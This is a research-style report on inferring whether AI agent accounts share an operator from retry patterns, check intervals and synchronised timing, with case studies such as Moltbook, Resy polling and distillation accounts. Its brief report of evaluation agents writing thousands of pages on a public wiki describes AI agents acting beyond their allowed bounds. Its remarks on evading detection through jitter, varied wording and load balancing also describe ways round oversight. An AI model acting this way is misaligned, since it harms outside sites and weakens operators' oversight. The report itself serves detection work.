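The provider has the clearest view of retries to its own service. OpenAI's Ruby library sends the attempt number in a header, according to Mintlify, so the provider doesn't have to infer it from the timing. But a provider that compares two customers' retries is largely comparing copies of a library it distributed itself. The provider also misses requests that never arrived because the connection failed. A network observer near the agent may see those attempts and the traffic to both the provider and the website, but encryption usually hides the error codes.

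Retries can also multiply when several layers of software each have their own retry rule. Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of five layers that each try three times, which can multiply the load on the last layer by $3^5 = 243$. In an agent, a framework such as Strands Agents might run on top of a model library that retries twice. Each of the framework's six attempts would then produce three requests, or 18 in all. The provider would see groups of three requests within about two seconds, separated by pauses that grow from four seconds to more than a minute. That pattern is more distinctive than either retry schedule alone, but anyone who combines the two products with their default settings will produce it.

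The website does see retries of its own pages, which follow rules set by the browser, the harness or the operator's code. The website's own scripts may also repeat a failed request, and they give every visitor's browser the same schedule. If the shop's accounts wait two, four and eight seconds between retries, the administrator should first check whether the shop's code is responsible. Even if it isn't, the schedule is close to standard advice. Google Cloud recommends starting with a short wait, such as one second, and then waiting two, four and eight. Two developers following that kind of advice could easily arrive at the same numbers.

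### Retries that the model chooses

Retry code usually repeats the same request after a wait set by a formula. A language model can also react to a failure by choosing a new action, such as rewording a search, retyping a field or returning to the previous page. The delay before such a retry includes the model's inference time.

A single error can lead to retries by both the harness and the model. Suppose a product page fails to load and the harness requests it again after 0.5 and 1 seconds. When both retries fail, the harness passes the error to the model. Seven seconds later, the agent searches for the product by name and opens it from the results. The first two retries follow the harness's settings, while the search is the model's choice, which the prompt may have influenced.

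The type of task also affects which retries appear. Repeating a page request is normally harmless, but repeating a payment could charge the customer twice if the first attempt succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. Amazon Builders' Library therefore warns against automatically retrying actions with side effects unless the service can recognise duplicates. After a failed payment, a careful agent might check the list of orders before trying again, while a careless one might just press the button again. An observer could not tell from either response how the same agent retries a page load.

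There is little evidence about retries chosen by an agent's model, and the closest observations come from experiments with other aims. Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern deleted and retyped its answers, with the number of deletions roughly proportional to the number of text fields. This suggests a routine rather than a reaction to errors. If Skyvern's model was supplying alternative answers, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the harness may still have determined when to try them. The students used the delete and backspace keys at rates comparable to Skyvern's, so the number of deletions alone wouldn't distinguish an agent from a person correcting mistakes.

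Browser Use is a more plausible case of recovery from failure. It numbers each button and field on a page, and the model refers to them by number. If the page changes, an old number may no longer point to the right field. Kang and colleagues suggest that Browser Use sometimes filled in a field incorrectly for this reason and had to fill it in again, which could explain why its number of inputs varied more between sessions than any other agent's. They also mention changes in how it completed the task as a possible cause, but they didn't test either explanation.

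Neither team returned server errors to its agents and timed what they did next. Kang and colleagues' website had a submit button that never worked, and counting each agent's clicks on it would give a simple measure of persistence. Retry habits could be distinctive. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier easily recognised UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which often got stuck, but its long and repetitive sessions alone might explain that.

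A shop could use its own outages to study retries chosen by the model. If its search stops working for ten minutes, every agent that visits during that time faces the same failure. Suppose the two accounts both replace "running shoes" with "trainers". This match is weak evidence of common control if most other agents looking for shoes do the same, and stronger evidence if the others repeat the original search or leave. Even then, the two accounts might only share a model or a prompt that the others lack.

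## Self-checks and other recurring actions

Agents also repeat actions when nothing has failed. The shop's two accounts come back every thirty minutes, whether or not the shop has added any listings. The time between an agent's recurring checks of its tasks, messages, state or a watched page is its self-check interval. Several kinds of recurring action can appear in a record:

| Recurring action | What usually sets the interval | Who can record it |
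|---|---|---|
| Waking up on a timer | Scheduler in the harness | Model provider, if the wake-up calls the model |
| Polling a page (loading it repeatedly to look for changes) | Prompt, model or harness | Website |
| Reading messages | Prompt or harness | Mail or chat service |
| Refreshing credentials | Expiry time chosen by the service that issued them | That service |
| Reviewing a task list | Prompt or harness | Model provider, and often nobody else |

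Refreshing credentials reveals the least about an operator. If a service's login tokens last an hour, every operator's agent has to renew them about once an hour.

One wake-up can start several of these actions. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) describes the HEARTBEAT.md file in OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025. The file lists tasks for the agent to check periodically without its user's involvement. OpenClaw's scheduler starts these checks every 30 minutes by default, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). The shop's two accounts, which also return every 30 minutes, may just be using this default.

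### Period and phase

The period of a recurring action is the time between occurrences, and the phase is when it happens within each period. If an account visits at 10:07, 10:37 and 11:07, its period is 30 minutes and its phase is seven minutes past the hour and half-hour. An account that visits at 10:21, 10:51 and 11:21 has the same period but a different phase.

The period is often a default, but the phase may depend on when the agent's software started. If a timer begins at launch, a restart changes the phase. Other schedules follow the clock. Cron, the standard scheduler on Linux computers, is usually set to run a 30-minute task on the hour and half-hour. Thousands of unrelated agents can share that phase, so two accounts that both visit at 10:00 and 10:30 are less suspicious than two that both visit at 10:07 and 10:37.

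### Finding a period in a log

Suppose one account visits the shop at 0, 30, 60, 120, 150, 180 and 210 minutes, having missed the check at 90 minutes. A histogram of the intervals shows five of 30 minutes and one of 60, which makes the 30-minute period obvious. The average interval is 35 minutes, which is not the length of any actual interval.

A histogram works less well when other visits fall between the checks. If the account's owner also visits at 130 minutes, one 30-minute interval becomes two, of ten and 20 minutes. Autocorrelation copes better because it doesn't depend on which visits are neighbours. The analyst divides the record into $N$ equal slots, sets $x_t$ to 1 if slot $t$ contains a visit and 0 if it doesn't, and compares the record with a copy of itself shifted by $k$ slots:

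$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N-k}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+k}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

With 24 ten-minute slots and the original seven visits, the results are:

| Shift (minutes) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.66 | −0.30 | −0.32 | 0.53 |

The peak at 30 minutes shows the period despite the missed check. There is also a peak at 60 minutes because events that repeat every 30 minutes also tend to occur 60 minutes apart.

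A periodogram tests possible periods directly. For each candidate period $T$, the analyst imagines a clock whose hand goes round once in $T$ minutes, and draws an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the hand at each visit. The score is the squared length of the sum of the arrows, divided by the number of visits $n$:

$$I(T) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{2\pi i\, t_j/T}\right|^2$$

For a period of 30 minutes, all seven arrows point the same way and the score is 7, the highest possible. For 25 minutes, they mostly cancel and the score is 0.9. Visits at random times would average about 1. Periods of 15 and 10 minutes also score 7, because every multiple of 30 is also a multiple of 15 and 10, so the analyst should choose the longest period with a high score. The direction of the summed arrow gives the phase. Seven visits are rarely enough, because an analyst who tries hundreds of periods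 will find some high scores by chance.

Security analysts have long used such methods to find malware. An infected computer often contacts its controller's server at regular intervals for instructions, and many malware authors add jitter to make the pattern harder to see. Ordinary programs also check for updates and new mail at regular intervals, so searching for regular patterns alone causes many false alarms. Investigators can also link infected computers through the controller's server that they contact. Agents' self-checks usually don't provide this evidence. The shop's two accounts, for example, both contact the shop, but so do all its other customers.

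### Two kinds of half-hourly schedule

Two agents can both check every 30 minutes, with a random variation of three minutes, and still leave different records. One follows a fixed grid. It aims for 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00, however late the previous check was. The other waits about 30 minutes after each check before it starts the next. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the random variation in check $k$, with a standard deviation of three minutes, the times of the checks are

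$$\text{fixed grid: } t_k = t_0 + 30k + \varepsilon_k \qquad\qquad \text{wait from last check: } t_k = t_{k-1} + 30 + \varepsilon_k$$

Suppose the 10:30 check happens four minutes late for both agents, and nothing else varies. The agent on the grid checks at 10:00, 10:34 and 11:00, with intervals of 34 and 26 minutes. The other agent checks at 10:00, 10:34 and 11:04, with intervals of 34 and 30 minutes.

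When checks follow a fixed 30-minute grid, a late check lengthens the interval before it and shortens the one after it. If check $k$ deviates from the grid by $\varepsilon_k$ minutes, the interval before it is $30 + \varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_{k-1}$. If the deviations are independent with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, each interval has a variance of $2 \times 3^2 = 18$. Successive intervals share one deviation with opposite signs, so their covariance is $-3^2 = -9$ and their correlation is $-9/18 = -0.5$. When each wait starts from the last check instead, the intervals are independent and their correlation is 0, but the errors accumulate, so the standard deviation of the total time after $k$ checks is $3\sqrt{k}$ minutes.

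| | Fixed grid | Wait from last check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of intervals (minutes) | 4.2 | 3 |
| Correlation of successive intervals | −0.5 | 0 |
| Typical error after 25 checks (minutes) | 3 | 15 |
| Typical error after 100 checks (minutes) | 3 | 30 |
| Expected periodogram score at 30 minutes, 100 checks | 68 | 10 |

The periodogram scores assume normally distributed variation. For the agent on the grid, the score keeps growing with the number of checks. For the other agent, it levels off at about 10 because later checks no longer line up with earlier ones. This second agent has the more regular intervals, so a simple measure of their spread would wrongly suggest that it keeps better time.

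An administrator can use the correlation to tell the two schedules apart. Collecting 100 intervals takes about two days and gives a standard error of about 0.1 for a correlation near 0, which is small enough to distinguish −0.5 from 0.

The fixed grid is more useful for linking sessions. If an account that visits at 7 and 37 minutes past each hour disappears, and a new account appears a week later with the same period and phase, the administrator has some reason, though not a strong one, to compare them further. If phases are spread evenly over 30 minutes, an unrelated account with the same period has a 1 in 15 chance of matching to within a minute either way. Among 300 such accounts, about 20 would match. Clock-based schedules make some phases more common, and the chance of a match is higher for those.

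When each wait starts from the last check, phase can link only sessions that are close together in time. Two hours after the account disappears, its next check is predictable to within about six minutes. After half a day the typical error is half a period, so the phase is effectively lost. The administrator can then use only the period, which may be a default. The period can also differ from the configured wait, because an agent that takes two minutes over each check and then waits 30 will return every 32 minutes.

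### Missed checks and the working day

Real schedules have many gaps. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenClaw agents were scheduled to run a check every 20 minutes for a week. An unbroken schedule would have produced 504 sessions per agent, but each had only about 400. Some sessions hit server or rate limits, and the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. All the agents had the same seven-step HEARTBEAT.md, which began with checking notifications and replying to comments. Other people could use the same file and schedule, as with any copied prompt.

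A schedule may also run only during the day. If OpenClaw is on a laptop that sleeps at night, its half-hourly checks will stop overnight, and a periodogram may show a 24-hour period as well as a 30-minute one. An agent with no timer that acts only when its owner sends it a message can also have a 24-hour period. Two unrelated accounts in the same city may both be active only from nine to five, which makes their hourly activity strongly correlated. An administrator can reduce this correlation by comparing the accounts only within working hours.

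Akamai has looked for daily rhythms in the AI traffic on its network. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, expected them in fetchers, which retrieve a page when someone asks an AI assistant a question, but not in crawlers, which collect pages in bulk. Traffic from ChatGPT's and Perplexity's fetchers fell at night in most regions, with Asia-Pacific and Japan a common exception. The crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity showed no discernible daily pattern. Claude's fetcher showed none either, although it also responds to users, and Lester acknowledges that this contradicts part of the hypothesis.

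These are Akamai's own data, and the vendor published them as charts without a statistical test. Each chart also combines a great many people's requests. The total can rise every morning even if no single user has a regular habit, so the charts can't show how well a daily rhythm would identify one agent. At most, the hours when an agent is busy suggest its user's time zone.

### Wake-ups on Moltbook

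Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, provided a large public record of agents that wake at regular intervals. Many of its members ran on OpenClaw. Moltbook gives them a file with instructions to add the site to their recurring tasks.

Published descriptions differ on how often the agents check it. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports an interval of about four hours. *Form Without Function*, published two months later, quotes an instruction to check when 30 minutes have passed since the last visit. Moltbook may have changed the file between the two papers.

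The 30-minute rule can also lead to visits more than 30 minutes apart. Suppose OpenClaw wakes an agent at 10:00, and the agent finishes with Moltbook and records the time at 10:02. At the next wake-up, at 10:30, only 28 minutes have passed since the recorded time. An agent that followed the rule strictly would skip Moltbook until 11:00 and so visit once an hour, even though both settings are 30 minutes.

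Li (2026) used the wake-ups in *The Moltbook Illusion* to separate scheduled posts from posts that people prompted. Scheduled posts should be evenly spaced, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. For the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts.

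| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of the 9,838 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Some of Moltbook's most famous content, including agents' claims to be conscious and a religion about crustaceans, spread worldwide as evidence of machine intelligence. Li traced six such phenomena and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

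The thresholds are less reliable than they look in the table, partly because five posts give only four intervals. If an agent posted at completely random times, its true coefficient would be 1, but four intervals would give a value below 0.5 about a fifth of the time. Some agents in the autonomous group may have posted too little for their irregularity to show. Li found that some agents looked regular over a shorter period but irregular over the full 14 days.

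An autonomous agent can also look irregular, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it wakes exactly on schedule but posts at random on a fraction $p$ of its visits, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is

$$\mathrm{CV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts on half its visits has a coefficient of 0.71, in the unclear range. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. This may help explain why Eziz (2026), cited in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, did not reliably find the four-hour rhythm in agents' posts. Moltbook could measure the wake-ups much better from its server, which receives a request at each check whether or not the agent posts.

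Li tested the method on data from a shutdown of Moltbook, which a security breach forced offline for about 44 hours. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under closer human direction returned first.

That conclusion is plausible, but the gap can make an agent's timing look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a coefficient of 1.02 and count as human-influenced. Agents that posted before the shutdown and soon after it all have such a gap, while those that joined later don't. Unless the calculation leaves the gap out, the test is partly circular. The comparison figure of 36.9% is also well below the 54.8% in the main results, probably because it covers a different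 set of agents. The contrast with 87.7% would be smaller if the comparison used 54.8%.

In two other checks, Li found no significant association between timing and either promotional language or the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li had expected both to be related to timing if all three reflected human influence. Li interprets the result as a sign that the measures capture different aspects of human influence, but we would also expect this result if one of them didn't capture human influence at all.

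Timing doesn't reliably distinguish between different kinds of human involvement. The OpenClaw agents tested in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) rarely used timers on their own and usually asked people for detailed instructions. People sometimes triggered a check by sending a message such as "check email", in which case the person set the timing but the agent still chose what to do. Conversely, someone can write an agent's opinions into its instructions once and let it post them every four hours.

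The coefficient of variation describes one account at a time, so it can't show that two accounts have the same operator. Two agents with a coefficient of 0.2 might act at different intervals and have different owners. Li also reports that four accounts posted 32% of all comments with sub-second coordination, a finding that came from comparing accounts with one another. The best evidence of who owned the agents came from the security breach. The security company Wiz found in Moltbook's exposed database that about 17,000 human accounts controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

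### An assistant that kept checking for a table

Polling can be far more frequent than a half-hourly wake-up. On 23 September 2026, CNN reported that the restaurant booking service Resy had banned an investor whose AI assistant had been looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib in New York. The assistant checked "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to the CNN report, as quoted in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026). The assistant was Instinct, according to Fingerprint, a security company that sells software to detect it. The investor had only sent the assistant a text message, and learned of the ban when he next tried to log in. Resy later restored his account.

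An article on the Israeli news site ynet, *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, gives more precise figures of about 200 requests an hour, or one every 18 seconds on average, with checks every 0.4 seconds when new tables became available. No person could keep that up all day, so the rate alone was good evidence of automation. The assistant was using the investor's own account, so Resy could tell who was responsible without analysing behaviour.

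Common control would be harder to infer if several accounts had polled Resy in this way. Instinct reportedly had more than 100,000 users in September, according to Fingerprint, and many of them may share its polling interval. Their requests might also arrive at the same moment, because everyone who wants a table at a popular restaurant has a reason to check when it releases new ones. The restaurant's timetable could therefore explain a burst of requests from many accounts, even without a common operator.

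## Linking sessions that show different identities

A classifier can name a source only if it has labelled examples from that source. The shop's administrator has traces from two suspicious accounts, but no traces labelled with the name of whoever controls them, which may be someone the shop has never dealt with. The administrator can still check whether the two traces come from the same source without identifying it, which is called linking. A handwriting examiner does much the same when comparing two anonymous letters.

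Two accounts can run the same software without being under common control. If both run Browser Use, the administrator still has to link them by comparing details that vary among Browser Use agents, such as prompts, schedules and changed settings.

### From traces to groups

An analyst usually extracts features from each trace, adjusts them for the task and site, scores each pair of traces, links the pairs that score above a chosen threshold, and groups the linked pairs.

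The features can be the familiar ones, such as the median pause or the share of page changes made by going back. To adjust them, the analyst compares each value $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ among other agents doing the same task on the same pages:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

| Account | Task | Median pause (seconds) | Usual for that task (mean, standard deviation) | Adjusted value |
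|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comparing products | 7 | 6, 1 | +1 |
| B | Paying | 9 | 8, 1 | +1 |
| C | Paying | 7 | 8, 1 | −1 |

A resembles C before the adjustment because both pause for seven seconds, but afterwards it resembles B because both are slower than usual for what they are doing.

The adjustment can also discard evidence. If two accounts look only at size 38 boots, an operator may have given both the same task, and comparing them only with other buyers of size 38 boots leaves out that evidence. The analyst can avoid this by weighing the shared task separately.

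The score still reflects anything the analyst doesn't adjust for. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 345,667 agent records from 21 public benchmarks, covering many models, tasks and harnesses. After controlling for task and harness, it still finds stable differences in behaviour, which it attributes to the underlying model. Two accounts that still match after the same adjustment may therefore match only because they use the same model.

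A simple score for a pair of accounts $a$ and $b$ is the distance between their adjusted values across all the features $k$:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_k (z_{a,k}-z_{b,k})^2}$$

If the accounts differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on three features, the distance is $\sqrt{0.04+0.01+0.09} = 0.37$. The formula weights every feature equally, so a difference counts almost twice when two features measure nearly the same thing, such as the mean and the median pause.

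An administrator can learn better weights without knowing who operates any account, by comparing sessions from the same account on different days. These sessions almost certainly share a source. But they also tend to share a harness, a machine and a task, so the method will match them more easily than it would link one operator's separate accounts.

The threshold depends on the score used. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes an analysis of "pump and dump" share scams that linked accounts with similar posts and removed links weaker than 0.9. That threshold applies to one measure of text similarity, so it can't be used to judge whether a distance of 0.37 between two agents is small. The shop's administrator would need to compare that distance with those between accounts known to be unrelated.

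*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) recommends choosing features to fit a specific suspicion about how accounts might be coordinating. The method then filters out weak links aggressively, which reduces false accusations but misses more real connections.

### Chaining

Suppose accounts A, B and C have median pauses of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 seconds, and the administrator links any two that differ by less than half a second. A matches B and B matches C, but A and C differ by 0.8 seconds and don't match. If the administrator groups every account that a series of links can reach, all three still end up together, which is called chaining.

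Chaining can produce a very large group even when the error rate is small. If a threshold wrongly links one in 500 pairs among 1,000 unrelated accounts, each account has about two false links on average. If those links fall at random, they join roughly 800 of the accounts into a single group.

Stricter grouping rules prevent this. One requires every pair in a group to match, so A could be grouped with B, or B with C, but not all three together. The choice between those two groups is arbitrary. Another rule uses a session's average distance from the members of a group. C is 0.4 seconds from B and 0.8 from A, an average of 0.6, which is too far for it to join a group that already contains A and B.

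Researchers still use the permissive rule. Pacheco and colleagues justify it by arguing that only suspicious links remain after their filtering. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), by Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, evaluates several methods, including one that applies no filter and labels every account in a chained group as coordinated.

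Combining matches from different times can also create chains. If A matched B on Monday and B matched C on Friday, a network built from the whole week's matches joins all three, even if A had left before C arrived. Weber and Falzon warn in *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) that discarding the times in this way may produce invalid associations between accounts.

### Similarity and synchrony

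The scores above measure similarity, which is how far two accounts share the same habits. Synchrony means that they act at the same moments. Two accounts that both pause for seven seconds between clicks are similar, but if one is active only in the morning and the other only at night, they are never synchronous. Accounts can also be synchronous without sharing any habits, as when an agent and a person both open a new listing the instant it appears.

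Suppose two accounts each act 50 times a day at random times. The chance that a particular action by the second account falls within one second of a particular action by the first, before or after, is 2 in 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. There are $50 \times 50$ pairs of actions, so the expected number of coincidences per day is

$$E = 50 \times 50 \times \frac{2}{86{,}400} \approx 0.06$$

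That is about one coincidence every 17 days. If the administrator counted 20 in a single day, something other than chance must have caused them, because the probability of so many at random is about one in $10^{43}$. Shared working hours wouldn't explain them either, since the expected number would rise only to 0.17 if both accounts acted only during the same eight hours.

The tiny probability rules out random timing but not separate owners. Suppose each account runs a task every hour on the hour, making up 24 of its 50 daily actions, and the start times have a standard deviation of half a second. Two such tasks begin within a second of each other about 84% of the time, so the accounts would coincide about 20 times a day. A page update could have the same effect. If the shop announces new listings 20 times a day and both agents open each announcement within a second, they will coincide 20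 times even if their owners are unconnected.

To test for an hourly schedule, the administrator can shift one account's record by exactly an hour and count the coincidences again. If the schedule caused them, about 19 will remain, because 23 of the 24 hourly tasks still line up. If one program was sending commands to both accounts at irregular times, nearly all of them will disappear. They will also disappear if both accounts were responding to irregular page updates, so the administrator should check whether other accounts that follow the same page responded at the same moments.

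Accounts under common control can also take turns instead of acting together. If an operator divides a queue of work between two accounts, one might act at 0, 20 and 40 seconds past the minute and the other at 10, 30 and 50. Each account's timing depends on the other's, but an administrator who counted only nearly simultaneous actions would miss the connection because the two always act ten seconds apart.

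### Methods from social media and fraud detection

Social networks developed many of these methods to find fake accounts. In 2013, researchers presented CopyCatch, which looked for groups of Facebook accounts that liked the same pages at about the same time. It relied on each account being able to like a page only once, so it didn't suit actions that accounts repeat, such as uploading photos.

Cao, Yang and colleagues presented SynchroTrap, which handles repeated actions, in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014). They noticed that attackers have a limited number of machines and often promise customers a certain number of followers by a deadline, so their accounts tend to act at around the same time. In one example, 450 accounts promoted diet pills on Facebook by uploading photos from a small set of network addresses over a week. The uploads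 of 450 ordinary accounts were much more spread out and came from far more addresses.

SynchroTrap matches two accounts' actions if they occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and involve the same object, such as a network address or an Instagram account to follow. It then calculates the accounts' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of distinct actions, counting each matched pair once. If one account has 40 actions, another has 50, and 30 of them match, the similarity is $30/(40+50-30) = 0.5$. SynchroTrap groups accounts with the permissive rule that allows chaining, so two accounts can be in the same group because each is similar to a third. It flags groups above a chosen size.

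The one-hour window is workable because the paired actions must also share an object. Two random accounts with 50 actions each a day would produce about 208 pairs of actions a day within an hour of each other, compared with 0.06 within a second. Few of the 208 pairs would involve the same Instagram account or network address.

In one month at Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists' review of a random sample of the accounts suggested a precision above 99%. That figure covers only whether the accounts were malicious, so it doesn't show that each group had one controller. In some applications, the matches also depended on network addresses, so the result doesn't measure how well behaviour alone works.

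The time window strongly affects what such a system finds. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (*Setting the clock*, 2026) studied 14 known influence campaigns on social media whose participating accounts had been identified in earlier work. They linked any two accounts that reposted the same post within the same window, and repeated the analysis with seven window lengths from ten seconds to a day. They used the earlier identifications only to check the results.

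Short time windows generally gave the purest groups. In the campaigns labelled Egypt/UAE and Ghana/Nigeria, more than 80% of even the short windows contained a group made up mostly of campaign accounts. In the Armenian campaign and one of the two Venezuelan ones, almost none did, because the accounts coordinated more slowly. Longer windows found more of these slow campaigns but also mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content. Overlapping the windows, so that a boundary wouldn't separate two actions a moment apart, made little difference.

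No single window would therefore suit every group of agents. A ten-second window might catch agents that respond to one command but miss an operator whose agents each wake every half-hour, at different times from one another. Panayiotou and colleagues also found that a group could consist almost entirely of campaign accounts even though its members rarely reposted the same thing twice within a window, so an analyst who ranked groups only by how often their members coincided could put the wrong ones at the top.

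### Coordinated language-model agents

These systems look for accounts that are suspiciously alike, but language models make it easy for accounts to differ. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) forecasts that groups of agents could pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content and adapting to people's responses. Some experimental support comes from BotSim, a simulated network of language-model bots cited in *TeleTwin* (2026), on which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy. However, BotSim tested whether detectors could recognise individual bots, not whether they could link several bots to one operator.

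Synchronised timing can link accounts even when their wording varies. Four accounts posted about a third of Moltbook's comments (131,399), nearly all of them on 5 February 2026. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The "sub-second coordination" in the paper's abstract seems to refer instead to the gaps between successive comments after the accounts switched to posting in batches.

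The 12-second gap is good evidence of a common cause. The accounts took an average of about 12 minutes to respond to a new post. If each had waited independently for an exponentially distributed time with that average, the median gap would have been about eight minutes. But four separately owned scripts that fetched the newest posts on the same schedule would also produce short gaps. The accounts' choice of targets is also inconclusive. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters, but any script that comments on new posts will find few upvotes on them.

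The text of the comments is ambiguous evidence of common control. Each account's comments were more varied than usual, which Li treats as evidence against a single operator. But comments from two different accounts were about as similar (0.160 on a scale where identical meaning scores 1) as two comments from the same account (0.157). One program writing for all four accounts could produce that result. Moltbook's ownership records could settle the question.

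Agents sometimes supply the links between sessions themselves. Between May and July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident, which confirms that the agents had a common operator. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) tried to work out which of 3,103 user names belonged to the same run. Network addresses did not help, because the 14,591 saved edits came from 14,277 different addresses.

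The evaluation had given each run a fictitious date, which many agents put in their user names or messages. Lütje grouped names that shared both a date and a type of task. Only 1,124 names had both, and 762 of those matched no other name, which left 362 names in 145 groups. The groups aren't certain, since two runs with the same date and type of task would merge. The agents also stated the date themselves, so it isn't a behavioural habit like timing. Even with one known operator and an explicit marker, the method linked only about 12% of all the names to another name.

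*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control. An analyst who finds such a pattern therefore can't assume that a person was directly controlling the agents.

### A browser update at a telecom carrier

The timing of a software update connected traffic in a real case, the stream of disguised agents at the telecom carrier. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt a new version of the browser the agents claimed to be, according to Cequence's figures in Help Net Security. In the agents' stream, the share using that version rose from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours.

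If customers' updates had been spread evenly over the two weeks, only about a seventh would have happened in any 48-hour period. Help Net Security says this kind of jump happens when one operator updates a fleet of cloud browsers it manages. That is a good explanation, especially since the traffic had begun the day after a personal agent launched.

The evidence is a change in the agents' surface identity rather than their habits. Because it describes the stream as a whole, an analyst must already have separated that stream from the customers' traffic to use it. A single account that updated early could easily belong to a customer.

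In this explanation, the operator runs the browsers, while the people who use the personal agent presumably decide what their agents do. Their tasks, such as checking trade-in offers, are things individual customers would want done. The update may therefore show who maintained the software without showing that one person was behind the accounts. Cequence's system rated more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

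### Accounts used to copy Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case of linked accounts. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

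| Company accused | Exchanges | Behaviour over time | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, coordinated timing | Shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | A later shift to extracting Claude's reasoning | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours; activity matched the company's public product plans | Request metadata, infrastructure |

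Anthropic reports coordinated timing and shared payment methods only for DeepSeek, whose campaign made up about 1% of the exchanges. It says these signs suggested "load balancing", the division of requests among accounts to increase capacity and avoid detection. Payment records are better evidence than timing that accounts are connected, because strangers who install the same software don't normally share a payment card.

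In all three campaigns, the volume, structure and focus of the prompts also differed from normal use. Many accounts sent variations of the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow ability. Those patterns helped Anthropic find the campaigns and group the accounts, but it identified the companies behind them from network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Anthropic says the metadata in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers.

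Moonshot's accounts were of several types, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation. This is an example of how one party's accounts can look unrelated because they reach the service in different ways, which is the opposite error to chaining.

Anthropic is both the accuser and the only source of these details, and it uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. In its post, Anthropic doesn't provide account-level data that outsiders could use to check the links, or state how often its detection systems group unrelated accounts by mistake.

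The companies' use of resellers makes linked accounts harder to interpret. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Linking those accounts would correctly show that one party controlled them, but not that every request came from a company copying Claude. A single account's trace could also contain requests from several customers, which would violate pair scoring's assumption that each trace has one source.

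### The missing test of operators

Searches of the research literature found no test of whether behaviour alone can distinguish operators who use the same software. In a convincing test, different operators would run the same model and harness, and an analyst would try to tell which agents belonged to each operator.

The closest evidence comes from *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), which compares 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter/X accounts. Across a wide range of features, agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Owners therefore seem to leave some trace in their agents, whether through instructions, everyday use or posts that they dictate. But this average tendency is weak evidence for linking a particular agent to its owner, because thousands of other owners might resemble the agent just as closely.

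A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit 40 people, give them all the same model and harness, and ask each person to run two agents on separate accounts with their own instructions and schedules. The agents should run on identical machines in the same data centre, so that the analyst couldn't match them by their host. Only 40 of the 3,160 possible pairs of agents would share an operator. An analyst who declared every pair unrelated would be right 98.7% of the time, so the researchers should report how many of the 40 true pairs the method finds and how many false ones it adds. They should also include people who keep every default setting.

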